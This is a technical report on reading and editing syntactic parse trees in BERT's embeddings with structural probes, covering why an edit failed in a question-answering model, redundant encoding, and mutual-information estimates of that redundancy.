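# Redundant encoding of syntax in language models, and dropout probes as a fix for failed interventions

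## How a parse is read from a language model and edited

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict words from large amounts of text. It is not given a grammar, but researchers can reconstruct most of a sentence's grammatical structure, called its parse, from the numbers inside the network. To test whether the network uses the parse, they can alter the numbers to describe a different one, let the network finish its computation, and check whether its answer changes. *What if This Modified That?* (Tucker, Qian and Levy, 2021) tried this on a question-answering model, whose answers did not consistently follow the edited parse. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (Tucker, Eisape and colleagues, 2022) proposed that this happens because the model stores the parse redundantly, in several parts of its internal vectors, so an edit can change a part that plays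 no role in the answer. As a remedy, it proposed the dropout probe, a tool for reading the parse that cannot depend on any single part.

### Tokens, layers and embeddings

Most current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector (a list of numbers). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every token's vector using information from the vectors of other tokens, so "boy" ends up with different numbers in different sentences. In this report, an embedding is the vector for one token at one layer. Most of the experiments below use BERT, a model that Google released in 2018. Of its two standard sizes, BERT-base has 12 layers and 768 numbers per embedding, and BERT-large has 24 layers and 1,024 numbers per embedding.

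BERT learns to predict hidden words in a passage from the words on both sides. GPT-2 learns to predict the next word, and each of its embeddings can draw only on the tokens to the left. This difference matters for grammar because later words often settle the structure of earlier ones. In "I watched her duck", "duck" is a noun if the next word is "quack" and a verb if it is "under". BERT's embedding of "duck" can reflect whichever word follows. Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues (2022) point out in *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models* that GPT-2's embedding of a word doesn't change when later words arrive, so any correction has to happen in the embeddings of those later words.

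Researchers can fine-tune either kind of model by training it further on a narrower task. For instance, a BERT fine-tuned for question answering takes a passage and a question and marks the stretch of the passage that answers the question.

### A parse as a table of distances

A dependency parse links each word of a sentence to the word it depends on. One word, usually the main verb, depends on nothing and forms the root. In "The girl saw the boy" the root is "saw"; "girl" and "boy" depend on it, and each "the" depends on its noun. That makes four links for five words. The depth of a word is the number of links between it and the root, and the distance between two words is the number of links on the path that joins them:

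| | The | girl | saw | the | boy | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| girl | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| saw | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| the | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| boy | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The distance between two words in the tree can differ sharply from their distance in the sentence. In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", an example from *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, "store" is right next to "was" but four links away from it in the tree. The chef is the one who was out of food, and "chef" is one link away from "was".

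The table of distances contains the whole tree except the direction of its links. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) gives the proof. Joining every pair of words at distance 1 recovers the tree, and counting links along the tree's paths recovers the distances. Depth gives the directions, because the deeper of two linked words is the dependent. A method that can predict distances and depths from embeddings can therefore predict parses.

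### The structural probe

A probe is a small network that researchers train to predict some property from the embeddings of a model whose own weights they leave frozen. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, built one for parse trees. Their hypothesis was geometric: somewhere in the space of embeddings, closeness between vectors should match closeness in the tree. It would be unreasonable to expect this of the raw embeddings, which also have to carry meaning, position and much else, so the probe first maps each embedding into a new space by multiplying it with a matrix B. For words i and j with embeddings hᵢ and hⱼ, the predicted distance is the squared length of the difference between the mapped vectors:

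d(i, j) = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

The entries of B are all that the probe learns. Writing t(i, j) for the true tree distance, training looks for the B that minimises

loss(B) = Σₛ (1/|s|²) Σᵢ,ⱼ | t(i, j) − d(i, j) |

The outer sum runs over the sentences of the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text with hand-made parses, and the inner sum runs over all pairs of words in a sentence s. Dividing by |s|², the number of pairs in a sentence of |s| words, keeps long sentences from dominating the total.

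Hewitt and Manning squared the distance in the formula because it worked better in practice, but there is also a geometric reason to do so. If every link in the tree were a step of length 1 at right angles to all the others, the two steps from "girl" to "boy" would put the words √2 apart in a straight line. The square of that is 2, which is their tree distance. By the Pythagorean theorem, the squared distance in this arrangement equals the tree distance for any pair of words in any tree, which is not guaranteed for the unsquared distance.

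To recover a parse for a new sentence, one computes d for every pair of words and finds the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words at the smallest total distance. Prim's algorithm builds this tree by starting from any word and repeatedly adding the shortest link between a connected word and an unconnected one. A depth probe is similar but has its own matrix, trained so that ‖Bhᵢ‖², the squared length of a single mapped embedding, matches the word's depth.

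On held-out sentences, the distance probe placed 82.5 percent of links correctly from the fifteenth layer of BERT-large and 79.8 percent from the seventh layer of BERT-base. Simply linking each word to its neighbour gets 48.9 percent right, and the probe gets 59.8 percent from a network with random weights that runs on word vectors containing no context. So a good part of the score requires no learned syntax, but the remaining gap of twenty points or more is hard to explain without it. GPT-2 does about as well, even though it works from left to right. Eisape and colleagues found that the distances read from its largest version correlate with the true ones at 0.85, the same as for BERT-base.

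The score also depends on the probe. Hall Maudslay and colleagues kept the matrix B but trained it with a loss used to train ordinary parsers, and recovered 11.1 percentage points more of the English links from a multilingual BERT. When Hewitt and Manning restricted the number of dimensions that B maps into, accuracy stopped improving at only 64 or 128, out of 768 or 1,024. They described the probe as finding the part of the space that encodes syntax, but "a part" would have been safer, because the loss does not reward B for finding every place from which the parse can be read.

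### Encoding and use

A successful probe shows that the embeddings encode the parse, in the sense that it can be extracted from them, but not that the model itself extracts it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, attributes this problem to the separation between the two networks. In his account, the model trains first, on its own task, and only supplies embeddings to the probe, so the probe's accuracy has no connection to the model's predictions.

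Probes can detect information that does not help a network with its task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks of types older than the transformer to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some of these networks only on examples in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe could still tell past from present in those networks' sentence vectors about 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. It did nearly as well as with networks trained on both tenses. Much of the tense information came from the pretrained word vectors from which training started. When training started from random vectors instead, the probe's accuracy fell to just over 60 percent.

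*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) compared how well a structural probe recovers trees from 32 transformer models with how often those models assign a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a minimally different ungrammatical one. Across the full set of grammar tests, the probe's performance did not significantly predict how often a model favored the grammatical sentence. This is evidence against treating a good probe score as a sign of grammatical competence, though a comparison between models cannot settle whether any one of them uses its parse.

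*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 articles on syntax in transformer models. Of the 147 studies that used probes, 85 percent reported recovering syntactic information. Only 19 percent of the reviewed articles used methods that intervene in a model, which are needed to show that the model uses this information.

### Changing the parse and watching the output

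In an intervention, the experimenter changes an embedding partway through the model's computation and records what happens to the output. In their 2021 paper, Tucker and colleagues describe this by splitting the model in two at some layer k. The first k layers turn a sentence into embeddings z, and the remaining layers turn z into an answer. The experimenter replaces z with a counterfactual embedding z′, from which the probe reads a different, chosen parse. To produce z′, the experimenter uses the probe to adjust z in many small steps, each bringing the probe's reading closer to the chosen parse. The weights of the probe and the model stay fixed throughout.

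Ambiguous sentences suit this test well because the same words have more than one parse. In "The girl saw the boy with the telescope", "with" depends on "saw" if the girl looked through the telescope, and on "boy" if the boy was carrying it. In the first parse, "with" is one link from "saw" and two from "boy", and "telescope" is at depth 2. In the second, the two distances are swapped and "telescope" is at depth 3. Researchers can edit the embeddings toward each parse, ask the model "Who had the telescope?", and compare its answers. If the model uses the parse to answer, the first edit should raise the probability of "the girl" and the second that of "the boy".

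Both parses are valid, so the edit moves the model from one sensible reading of the sentence to another. The direction of the change in the model's output is also informative. Deleting all syntactic information might disturb the output for many reasons, but a shift toward the answer that fits the chosen parse is much less likely to happen by accident. A change in the probe's prediction is not evidence, because the procedure adjusts the embedding until that prediction changes.

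Suppose, then, that the probe reports the new parse and the model's answer stays put. Four explanations are open:

- The model does not use the parse. It may answer from word order, or from what people usually do with telescopes, and the structure in its embeddings is left over from earlier training or serves some other purpose.
- The edit missed the part of the embedding that the model reads. If the parse sits in two places, the probe may have learned to read one while the later layers draw on the other.
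- Later layers undid the edit. The edited embeddings still carry the identity and order of the words, from which the remaining layers might work out the original parse again.
- The test could not have shown an effect. One of the models that Tucker and colleagues examined in 2022 gave the same verdict on every test sentence before any edit, and with a model like that it is hard to tell an unused parse from an unsuitable question.

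Only the first of these is a true negative. Each of the others can produce a false negative, where the test finds no use of a property that the model does use. The remedy is a probe that covers more of the embedding if the original probe missed a copy of the property, edits at several layers if later layers undo the edit, and new test sentences if the model never varies its answer.

Repair by later layers is the hardest of the four to assess. The nearest evidence concerns a related idea, that late layers erase syntactic information before it reaches the output. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (Lu, Wang and Huang, 2026) looked for such erasure in Qwen3, a family of models from Alibaba that often gave wrong answers about who does what in sentences such as "John promised Mary to leave". Probes could still pick out the right person from embeddings near the end of the network, which counts against erasure.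 But those embeddings were unedited, and a network that preserves its own parse might still overwrite one that an experimenter inserted.

A successful intervention can mean that the model uses the parse, or only that the edit also changed something correlated with it. The second is possible because a probe can score well on a property absent from the embeddings by relying on a correlated one, as *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) showed on artificial data.

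## The 2021 edit that failed in a question-answering model

Researchers had already edited a language model's activations to change its grammatical behavior before 2021, but for a much simpler property than a parse. In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) trained probes on the activations of an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sentence one word at a time. The probes predicted whether the sentence's main verb should be singular or plural. Just after the network had read the subject, the researchers changed its activations to move the probes' predictions slightly toward the correct answer, then let it read on. The edit raised the share of test sentences in which the network gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one from 78.1 to 85.4 percent. In nonsense sentences with the same grammar, the share rose from 70.7 to 75.6 percent.

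In 2021, Tucker and colleagues extended this kind of edit from a single yes-or-no property to whole parse trees, and from an LSTM to two BERT models. The model that fills in masked words changed its predictions to fit the edited parse, but the model that answers questions did not.

### Gradient descent on the embeddings

Tucker and colleagues produced the counterfactual embedding z′ by gradient descent, the method that normally adjusts a network's weights during training. They began with z′ as a copy of the real embeddings z at layer k. The loss L measures how far f(z′), the probe's reading, is from the chosen parse s′. Its gradient gives, for every number in z′, the direction and rate at which the loss would change if that number changed. Each update moves z′ a little way against the gradient:

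z′ ← z′ − η ∇L(f(z′), s′)

Here the gradient is with respect to z′, and η sets the size of the step.

Suppose the linear distance probe puts words i and j further apart than they are in the chosen parse. Up to a constant, the gradient of that pair's error with respect to hᵢ is 2BᵀB(hᵢ − hⱼ). Subtracting it from hᵢ brings the two embeddings closer together under the distance defined by B. If the predicted distance is too small, the sign flips and the step moves them apart. Each word belongs to many pairs, so the actual step is the sum of many such updates.

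Tucker and colleagues made the updates with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each number, at a learning rate of 0.0001. They stopped after 5,000 updates in a row without a reduction in the loss. In brief trials, a limit as low as 50 gave similar results. Each edit took less than a minute on a desktop graphics card.

The experiment tested whether the features of the embedding that the probe uses are connected to those that the later layers use. The loss depends only on the probe's prediction and the chosen parse, so the procedure doesn't optimize for any particular output. A shift in the output toward the answer that fits the chosen parse would therefore show that the two sets of features are connected.

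### Two models, four probes and four sets of sentences

The Mask model was a version of BERT-large trained to predict masked words. The QA model was a BERT model fine-tuned on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages in which each answer is a span of text from the passage. Tucker and colleagues edited 25 sets of embeddings in each model, which corresponds to the outputs of 24 layers plus the first layer's input.

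For each of these sets, they trained four probes on 5,000 sentences from the Penn Treebank. Two were Hewitt and Manning's linear depth and distance probes. The other two also predicted distances, but had two or three layers with a nonlinear function between them, so they could detect patterns that a linear probe cannot.

Researchers had often avoided such probes, because a powerful enough probe might compute the parse itself from the words in the embeddings. Tucker and colleagues could accept this risk because the intervention checks for it. If a probe does its own parsing, an edit made through it should change the probe's prediction but not the model's output.

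They wrote two sets of ambiguous sentences for each model, mostly by filling templates with every combination of a few words:

| Suite | Model | Example | The two parses | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | Mask | The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling. | The dog alone was falling, or the boy and the dog were | 243 |
| NP/Z | Mask | When the dog scratched the vet ___ ran. | "The vet" is the subject of "ran" and the blank takes an adverb ("immediately"), or "the vet" is the object of "scratched" and the blank takes a new subject ("she") | 60 |
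| RC | QA | The smart women and rich men who were desperate bribed the judge. Who was desperate? | Both groups were desperate, or only the rich men | 192 |
| NP/VP | QA | The woman poked the boy with the stick. Who had the stick? | The woman had the stick, or the boy did | 144 |

NP/Z stands for "noun phrase or zero", the two things that can follow the first verb. It is a classic ambiguity in research on human reading because people tend to take "the vet" as the verb's object and have to backtrack when they reach "ran". Of the 60 sentences, 24 came from a psycholinguistic study by Tabor and Hutchins. RC stands for "relative clause", and NP/VP for the choice between attaching "with the stick" to the noun phrase "the boy" or to the verb phrase.

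The edits are meant to change the tree only slightly. In "As the author wrote the book ___ grew", the two parses share six of their seven links and differ only in whether "book" attaches to "wrote" or to "grew". Moving that link changes the distance between words in 12 of the 28 pairs, counting the blank as a word, but it changes the depth of only two of the eight words ("book" and the "the" in front of it). An edit made with a depth probe therefore has far fewer values to change than one made with a distance probe, at least in this sentence.

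### How they scored the output

The Mask model spreads its prediction over more than 30,000 words, but Tucker and colleagues looked only at a short list of candidates: five for the Coordination suite ("was", "is", "were", "are" and "as") and 18 for NP/Z, which they collected from the model's most likely predictions with and without edits. They rescaled the candidates' probabilities to add up to 1, then summed them separately for each parse. The resulting score shows the relative probability of, say, the candidate adverbs and nouns, but not how much probability the candidates had in total before rescaling.

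The QA model outputs one probability distribution for the answer's first word and another for its last. In the RC example, "The smart women and rich men" and "rich men" are both sensible answers, and both end at "men", so they differ only in where they start. The score was the total probability that the answer starts in the first noun phrase ("The smart women").

For both models, Tucker and colleagues tested at the 1 percent significance level whether an edit changed the score compared with the unedited embeddings, and whether editing toward one parse had a different effect from editing toward the other. The second test is more informative because any disturbance common to both edits cancels out.

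### The Mask model followed the distance edits

Edits through the three-layer distance probe moved the Mask model's predictions in the expected direction on both suites. In the Coordination suite, editing toward the plural parse raised the probability of plural verbs above its unedited level at layers 6 to 14 and some others. At layers 4 to 21, it raised that probability more than editing toward the singular parse did. In the NP/Z suite, editing toward the adverb parse raised the probability of adverbs above its unedited level at layers 4 to 13. At layers 5 to 19, the probability was higher than after editing toward the noun parse.

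For example, in the sentence about the author, the unedited model filled the blank with "it" or "they". Editing layer 5 toward the parse in which the book grew made adverbs such as "suddenly" more likely, while editing toward the parse in which the author wrote the book made nouns and pronouns more likely.

These shifts are good evidence that the Mask model uses something closely tied to the parse. They appeared over many neighboring layers, each with a separately trained probe, and on two ambiguities. The linear and two-layer distance probes also produced the effect, though the linear probe's was weaker. Tucker and colleagues took this as a reason to doubt the standard advice to keep probes simple.

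Neither the depth probe nor its multi-layer versions produced a consistent change on either suite. Tucker and colleagues concluded that the Mask model relies on a representation of syntax based on distances rather than depths. That is possible, but depth is itself a distance (from the root), and the depth probes could predict it well from the same embeddings. With only the depth probe, the same experiment would have suggested that the Mask model doesn't use syntax at all. So one probe can give a null result in a model that responds to interventions using another, which matters for interpreting the QA results.

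### The QA model did not

In the QA model, the probes were about as accurate as in the Mask model, but the edits had smaller and less consistent effects. With the three-layer distance probe, the best performer in the Mask model, the answer depended more on which layer Tucker and colleagues edited than on which parse they chose. If an edit worked through syntax, the choice of parse should matter more, and the two parses should shift the answer in different directions. None of the other probes did better.

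On the RC suite, the model put roughly 90 percent of its probability on the first noun phrase, the answer that includes both groups, before any edit. Edits so had little room to raise that probability but plenty of room to lower it. Even so, edits toward the parse in which only the rich men were desperate did not lower it consistently. A ceiling effect can therefore explain only the failure to raise the probability.

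The NP/VP suite has a different weakness: the meanings of the words in some templates favor one reading. In "The man buried the stranger with the shovel", for example, the shovel is probably the tool. A model could answer questions about such sentences from word meanings alone, even if it relied on the parse when the words don't favor either reading.

Tucker and colleagues also checked the edits by reconstructing trees from the edited QA embeddings. The trees matched the chosen parses, so they inferred that the model did not use that structure in its answers. The check rules out the possibility that gradient descent got stuck before it reached the chosen parse. But it uses the same probe as the edit, so it cannot show that the later layers would also detect the new parse.

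Their overall conclusion was more careful. They wrote that the results suggest, "but admittedly cannot definitely prove", that the QA model had not learned to use the syntactic information detected by the probes. This conclusion covers only the information the probes detected, so the model could still use syntactic information stored elsewhere.

### Whether fine-tuning explains the difference

Tucker and colleagues supported their reading with an earlier finding that fine-tuning can make a model's representations less like human ones. In *Linking artificial and human neural representations of language*, Gauthier and Levy (2019) fine-tuned BERT on four tasks, including question answering with SQuAD. They then tried to predict each model's sentence vectors from brain scans of eight people who had read the same 384 sentences. The predictions were significantly worse for every fine-tuned model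 than for the original BERT, except the model trained on paraphrase detection.

This is weak support for the claim that the QA model doesn't use syntax, because a model can match the brain data well without encoding syntax well. Gauthier and Levy also trained BERT to fill in missing words in text with the words of each paragraph shuffled. As this training went on, a structural probe recovered parses less and less accurately, yet the model came to match the brain scans better than the original BERT did. One explanation they suggest is that this kind of brain scan may be too slow to capture syntactic computations.

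Pérez-Mayos, Carlini and colleagues (2021) provide more direct evidence of how fine-tuning affects the parse. In *On the Evolution of Syntactic Information Encoded by BERT's Contextualized Representations*, they trained structural probes on layer 7 of BERT-base at 30 points during fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on SQuAD slowly reduced the share of links that the distance probe placed correctly, but the correlation between predicted and true distances stayed stable.

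Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020), in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, likewise found only small drops in structural-probe scores after training on SQuAD, mostly near the final layer. Another kind of probe, which labels the grammatical relation between two words, fell by 2.5 points from 95.5. A BERT with random weights scored 18.2 points lower. They also compared the embeddings of the original and fine-tuned models directly and found differences mainly in the top layers.

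So question-answering training probably didn't erase the parse, which is consistent with the high accuracy of the 2021 probes on the QA model. If the larger model behaves like BERT-base, its lower and middle layers should also have stayed fairly similar to those of a model that was never fine-tuned. Those are the layers where the edits worked best in the Mask model. Fine-tuning changed the upper layers most, which turn the embeddings into an answer. The upper layers may have stopped using the parse, or they may have started reading it from a part of the embeddings that the probes don't cover.

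The comparison between the two models is also limited, because Tucker and colleagues did not run any suite on both. The models differed in their training, the ambiguities they were tested on, and the kind of output the experimenters scored. The success with the Mask model shows that gradient edits can work in a BERT, but not that they would have worked on relative clauses, or on the attachment of "with the stick", even in a model that had not been fine-tuned.

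### The comparison with adversarial attacks

Reviewers of the study also worried that the edits resemble adversarial attacks. In a typical attack on an image classifier, someone uses gradients to find a change to an image that is too small for a person to notice but makes the classifier give a wrong answer. The error shows that the classifier is fragile, but not how it normally recognizes things. An edited embedding might likewise change the model's output by exploiting a quirk of the network.

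Tucker and colleagues replied that both parses of each test sentence are valid, so they were not pushing the model toward an error. They were also looking for embeddings that change the outputs of both the probe and the model, whereas an attack needs to change only its target's output. They argued that an edit that changes only the probe's output is also informative, because it reveals a mismatch between the probe and the model.

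This is a fairly strong defense of the positive result. The gradients came from the probe, and there is no obvious reason why an attack on the probe would make the Mask model favor plural verbs after one edit and singular verbs after the other. The defense is weaker for the negative result, because the edit targeted the probe and may have fooled it the way an attack fools an image classifier. The reconstructed trees would still have looked right, but we would not expect the QA model's answer to change. A separate probe not used in the edit could have helped detect this. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2025) later measured the reliability of such edits directly and reports that nonlinear edits are almost always more reliable than linear ones.

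### Two models that would give the same result

The 2021 data cannot show whether the model doesn't use the parse or the edit missed the copy it uses. For example, suppose the embedding for "stick" consists of two numbers, both of which store the word's depth in the parse tree. If the woman has the stick, the depth is 2 and the embedding is (2, 2). A probe can predict the depth perfectly from the second number alone, and its training does not penalize it for not using the first.

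The experimenter now edits the embedding toward the parse in which the boy has the stick, where the depth is 3. The probe doesn't use the first number, so that number's gradient is zero and it stays at 2. The edit produces (2, 3), and the probe outputs the new parse. A model that takes the depth from the first number still gets 2 and answers "the woman", as does a model that doesn't use either number and relies on how sticks are usually used. In both cases the experimenter sees an accurate probe, a successful edit and an unchanged answer, although the first model depends entirely on the parse.

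A probe trained on real embeddings rarely gives any number a weight of exactly zero, and Adam can move a number with a small but steady gradient about as far as one with a large gradient. An edit may therefore change much more of the embedding than the example suggests. But the direction of each change still comes from the probe's weights. Where those weights are small and partly accidental, the change may not resemble what the model would have stored for the other parse.

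The experiment needed a probe that relies on both numbers. More steps of the same edit would not settle the question, because the procedure already ran until the probe's loss stopped improving. In 2022, Tucker and colleagues built such a probe and found that a smaller question-answering BERT responded to the edited parse. Their explanation assumes that BERT's embeddings contain the parse more than once, which they tested separately.

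## Measuring whether BERT stores the parse redundantly

Tucker and colleagues' 2022 explanation is that BERT's embeddings store the parse more than once, and that a probe can learn to use a different copy from the one the model uses. They tested the first claim by measurement and supported the second with a simplified example.

### An embedding with two copies

This example is like the stick example, except that each copy is a whole vector describing the sentence's parse. The later layers use only copy 1 and the probe learns to use only copy 2, so the edit changes only copy 2 and the answer stays the same. Under Tucker and colleagues' gradient-based definition, the later layers use a copy if a small change to it would change their output.

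The assumption about the probe is the less secure of the two. If the copies are equal, gradient descent adjusts the probe's weights on both by the same amount at every training step. A probe whose weights start close to zero therefore ends up using both copies about equally, and an edit made through it changes both. The probe can end up mostly using one copy only if its starting weights are uneven or the copies differ. For instance, it will put less weight on a noisier copy.

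The assumption about the model is also extreme, since a model could read both copies. Suppose both copies hold the number 2, the edit changes one to 3, and the model takes the average. It gets 2.5, so the edit still has an effect, but a weaker one than it should. Partial mismatches like this are probably more common in real networks than the complete mismatch in the example.

### Mutual information and how MINE estimates it

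To look for redundancy in BERT, Tucker and colleagues measured how much each half of an embedding reveals about a word's depth in the parse tree. Their measure was mutual information, which builds on entropy. If D is the depth of a randomly chosen word and p(d) is the probability of depth d, the entropy of D is

H(D) = −Σ p(d) ln p(d)

This is the uncertainty about the depth before one looks at the embedding. With the natural logarithm, the unit is the nat. Eight equally likely depths, for example, have an entropy of ln 8, or about 2.1 nats. The mutual information between an embedding Z and the depth is the amount by which knowing Z reduces this uncertainty:

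I(Z, D) = H(D) − H(D | Z)

It is zero if the embedding does not help predict the depth, and equals H(D) if the embedding fully determines the depth. Unlike a correlation, it also captures nonlinear relationships.

An exact calculation would require the full probability distribution of the embeddings, which nobody has. Tucker and colleagues therefore used the Mutual Information Neural Estimator (MINE), a method that Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Mutual Information Neural Estimation*. MINE trains a network T to score pairs of an embedding and a depth. Some pairs are real, and others combine an embedding with the depth of a randomly chosen word. Training maximizes

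E_real[T] − ln E_shuffled[eᵀ]

where E is the average over pairs of each kind. This value cannot exceed the true mutual information, whatever the network T, and it reaches the true value if T is the best possible scoring function. If embeddings contained no information about depth, real and shuffled pairs would look alike and no network could push the value above zero.

### The overlap between the two halves

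Tucker and colleagues used three versions of BERT-base, which were the Mask model, the QA model, and an NLI model fine-tuned for natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another). They ran the first 5,000 examples of the Penn Treebank through each model and took the 768-number embeddings from the fourth layer. They split each embedding into Z₁, the first 384 numbers, and Z₂, the last 384. The MINE network passed the embedding and the depth through separate linear layers of 64 units, joined the results, and processed them in two layers of 1,024 units. They trained it for 50 passes through the data, in batches of 32 examples.

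If the halves held entirely different information about depth, and each could be read without the other, I(Z₁, D) and I(Z₂, D) would add up to I(Z, D). A larger sum means that it counts some information twice. The last column of the table gives this overlap, I(Z₁, D) + I(Z₂, D) − I(Z, D):

| Model | I(Z₁, D) | I(Z₂, D) | I(Z, D) | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| QA | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
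| NLI | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.2 |

The values are in nats and averaged over five runs. Their standard deviations are below 0.2, so random variation between runs cannot explain the overlap. Tucker and colleagues conclude that the full embedding provides little or no more information than either half. This is true for Z₂, which provides at most 0.1 nats less than the full embedding, but not for Z₁, which provides 0.5 nats less in the Mask and NLI models.

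The overlap can also understate how much the halves share. *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) describes a way to divide the information that two sources give about a target into four parts: what only one source provides, what only the other provides, what both provide (redundant information), and what emerges only from the two together (synergistic information). Two coin tosses are purely synergistic with respect to whether they match, because neither toss alone is any help. The information in one source is its unique part plus the redundant part, an equation that *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) spells out. Adding up the two halves of an embedding therefore counts the redundant part twice and the synergistic part not at all, so

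overlap = redundant information − synergistic information

Synergistic information cannot be negative, so the true redundancy is at least as large as the true overlap.

### Errors in the estimates

This assumes that the table's numbers are accurate. MINE is supposed to give lower bounds, and we calculate the overlap by subtracting one of them, I(Z, D). If MINE missed more of the information in 768 numbers than in 384, I(Z, D) would be too low and the overlap too high.

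MINE is known to make this kind of error. In *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, Song and Ermon (2019) estimated the mutual information between an image and its top rows. They then repeated the estimate for two unrelated images at once, which should double the result. When the top rows covered much of the image, MINE's estimate for two images was hardly higher than for one. An estimator with this fault, applied to BERT, could find an overlap between halves that share nothing.

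Fortunately, there is a limit to how far I(Z, D) can have been underestimated. An embedding cannot remove more uncertainty about the depth than there was to begin with, so I(Z, D) is at most H(D). It follows that

overlap ≥ I(Z₁, D) + I(Z₂, D) − H(D)

This inequality does not involve the estimate for the full embedding. In the Mask model, the estimates for the two halves add up to 4.8 nats. If both are true lower bounds, the halves must overlap unless H(D) is at least 4.8 nats. An entropy that high would need more than 120 depths, all about equally common. But a word's depth is always less than the number of words in its sentence, and sentences in the Penn Treebank's newspaper text average about 24 words.

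*Mean Hierarchical Distance Augmenting Mean Dependency Distance* (Jing and Liu, 2015) measured the depth of words in the same newspaper text and found an average of 3.41, which gives a tighter limit on H(D). For a given mean depth m, the entropy is at most (m + 1) ln(m + 1) − m ln m, or about 2.4 nats here. But this average gives each sentence equal weight, and words in longer sentences tend to be deeper, with average depth rising by about 0.09 for each extra word in the sentence. Even if the typical word were in a sentence ten words longer than average, the mean depth would be about 4.3 and the limit about 2.6 nats. The Mask model's halves would then overlap by at least 4.8 − 2.6 = 2.2 nats.

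Another problem with the table is that its estimates of I(Z, D), 2.7 and 2.8 nats, exceed the same limit, the total uncertainty about D. The mean depth would have to be at least 5 to allow 2.7 nats and about 5.5 to allow 2.8. The comparison is not exact, because Jing and Liu used a different annotation scheme and left out punctuation, but some of the estimates are probably too high.

MINE's estimate of a lower bound can be too high because the bound holds for exact averages, and MINE has to use samples. *Neural Estimation and Optimization of Directed Information over Continuous Spaces* (2022) notes that MINE is a proven lower bound only in the limit of large samples. The average of eᵀ over a small batch is very noisy, and Song and Ermon proved that its variance grows exponentially with the mutual information when T is the ideal scoring function. The logarithm of a noisy average tends to be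 too low, and MINE subtracts this logarithm, so its estimate tends to be too high. Fifty passes through the same data could also let the network memorize some pairs, which would raise the estimate further unless the researchers calculated it on new sentences. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025) point out in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* that no estimator works well on every finite dataset, and that high-dimensional data are especially hard.

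The argument from entropy holds even if the estimates are quite far off. The halves overlap as long as their true values add up to more than H(D), which is 2.6 nats. The Mask model's total of 4.8 would have to be almost twice the true figure for the overlap to vanish, but the overestimate we can infer from the full embeddings is only a few tenths of a nat. So I think the overlap is real, but its size in the table is not reliable.

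The limit also helps resolve a discrepancy in the 2022 paper's appendix, which prints MINE's bound without the logarithm, as E_real[T] − E_shuffled[eᵀ]. This is still a valid lower bound, but it is always at least 1 nat below the version with the logarithm, because x ≥ 1 + ln x for every positive x. Belghazi and colleagues give a second bound without a logarithm, but it has eᵀ⁻¹ in place of eᵀ, which removes the 1-nat gap. If Tucker and colleagues had trained with the printed formula, the true values of I(Z, D) should be at least 3.7 nats, which would require the average word to be more than 14 links from the root. The logarithm is therefore probably missing only from the text.

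### What the overlap leaves open

Even a perfect estimator would not have settled the question. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that a model almost certainly never produces the same embedding for two different words in context, because there are infinitely more possible vectors than sentences. If so, each embedding identifies its sentence and the word's position in it, and therefore contains as much information about the parse as the sentence does. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) later proved a similar result for models that read from left to right, under certain conditions. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) reports that GPT-2 meets those conditions.

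The argument of Pimentel and colleagues applies to half of an embedding (384 numbers) just as well as to the whole (768). Each half should therefore contain all the available information about depth, even in an untrained network with random weights. The exact overlap would then be close to its maximum for almost any network, and the inequality that Tucker and colleagues tested would hold almost automatically.

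The table can measure how much a network of MINE's size extracts from each half. This is arguably the more useful quantity, since the later layers of BERT also have limited capacity. But it needs a comparison, such as a network with random weights or embeddings that represent only the word and not its context, because some of the overlap could come from storing the word's identity twice. For example, both halves might encode that a word is "the", which is always deeper in the tree than its noun. Pimentel and colleagues found that, across eleven languages, BERT's embeddings gave at most 12 percent more information about the grammatical relation between two linked words than embeddings without context did.

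*Conditional probing* (2021) offers a way to account for this. It trains one probe on a baseline, such as the word's identity, and another on the baseline together with the embedding, then subtracts the first probe's performance from the second's. Researchers could do this for Z₁, Z₂ and the full embedding. If the gains from the two halves added up to much more than the gain from the full embedding, that would be better evidence that the halves share information about the parse itself.

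The test also does not count how many separate directions encode the parse, because its result depends on how the embedding is split into halves. Suppose a network stored depth by adding the same amount to all 768 numbers of an embedding, with a larger amount for deeper words. Each half would then reveal the depth, and the overlap would be as large as possible, although the embeddings would vary with depth along only one direction. If we rotated the coordinate axes so that the first axis pointed in this direction, only the first number would depend on depth and the overlap would disappear, even though a linear probe on the whole embedding could predict depth just as well as before.

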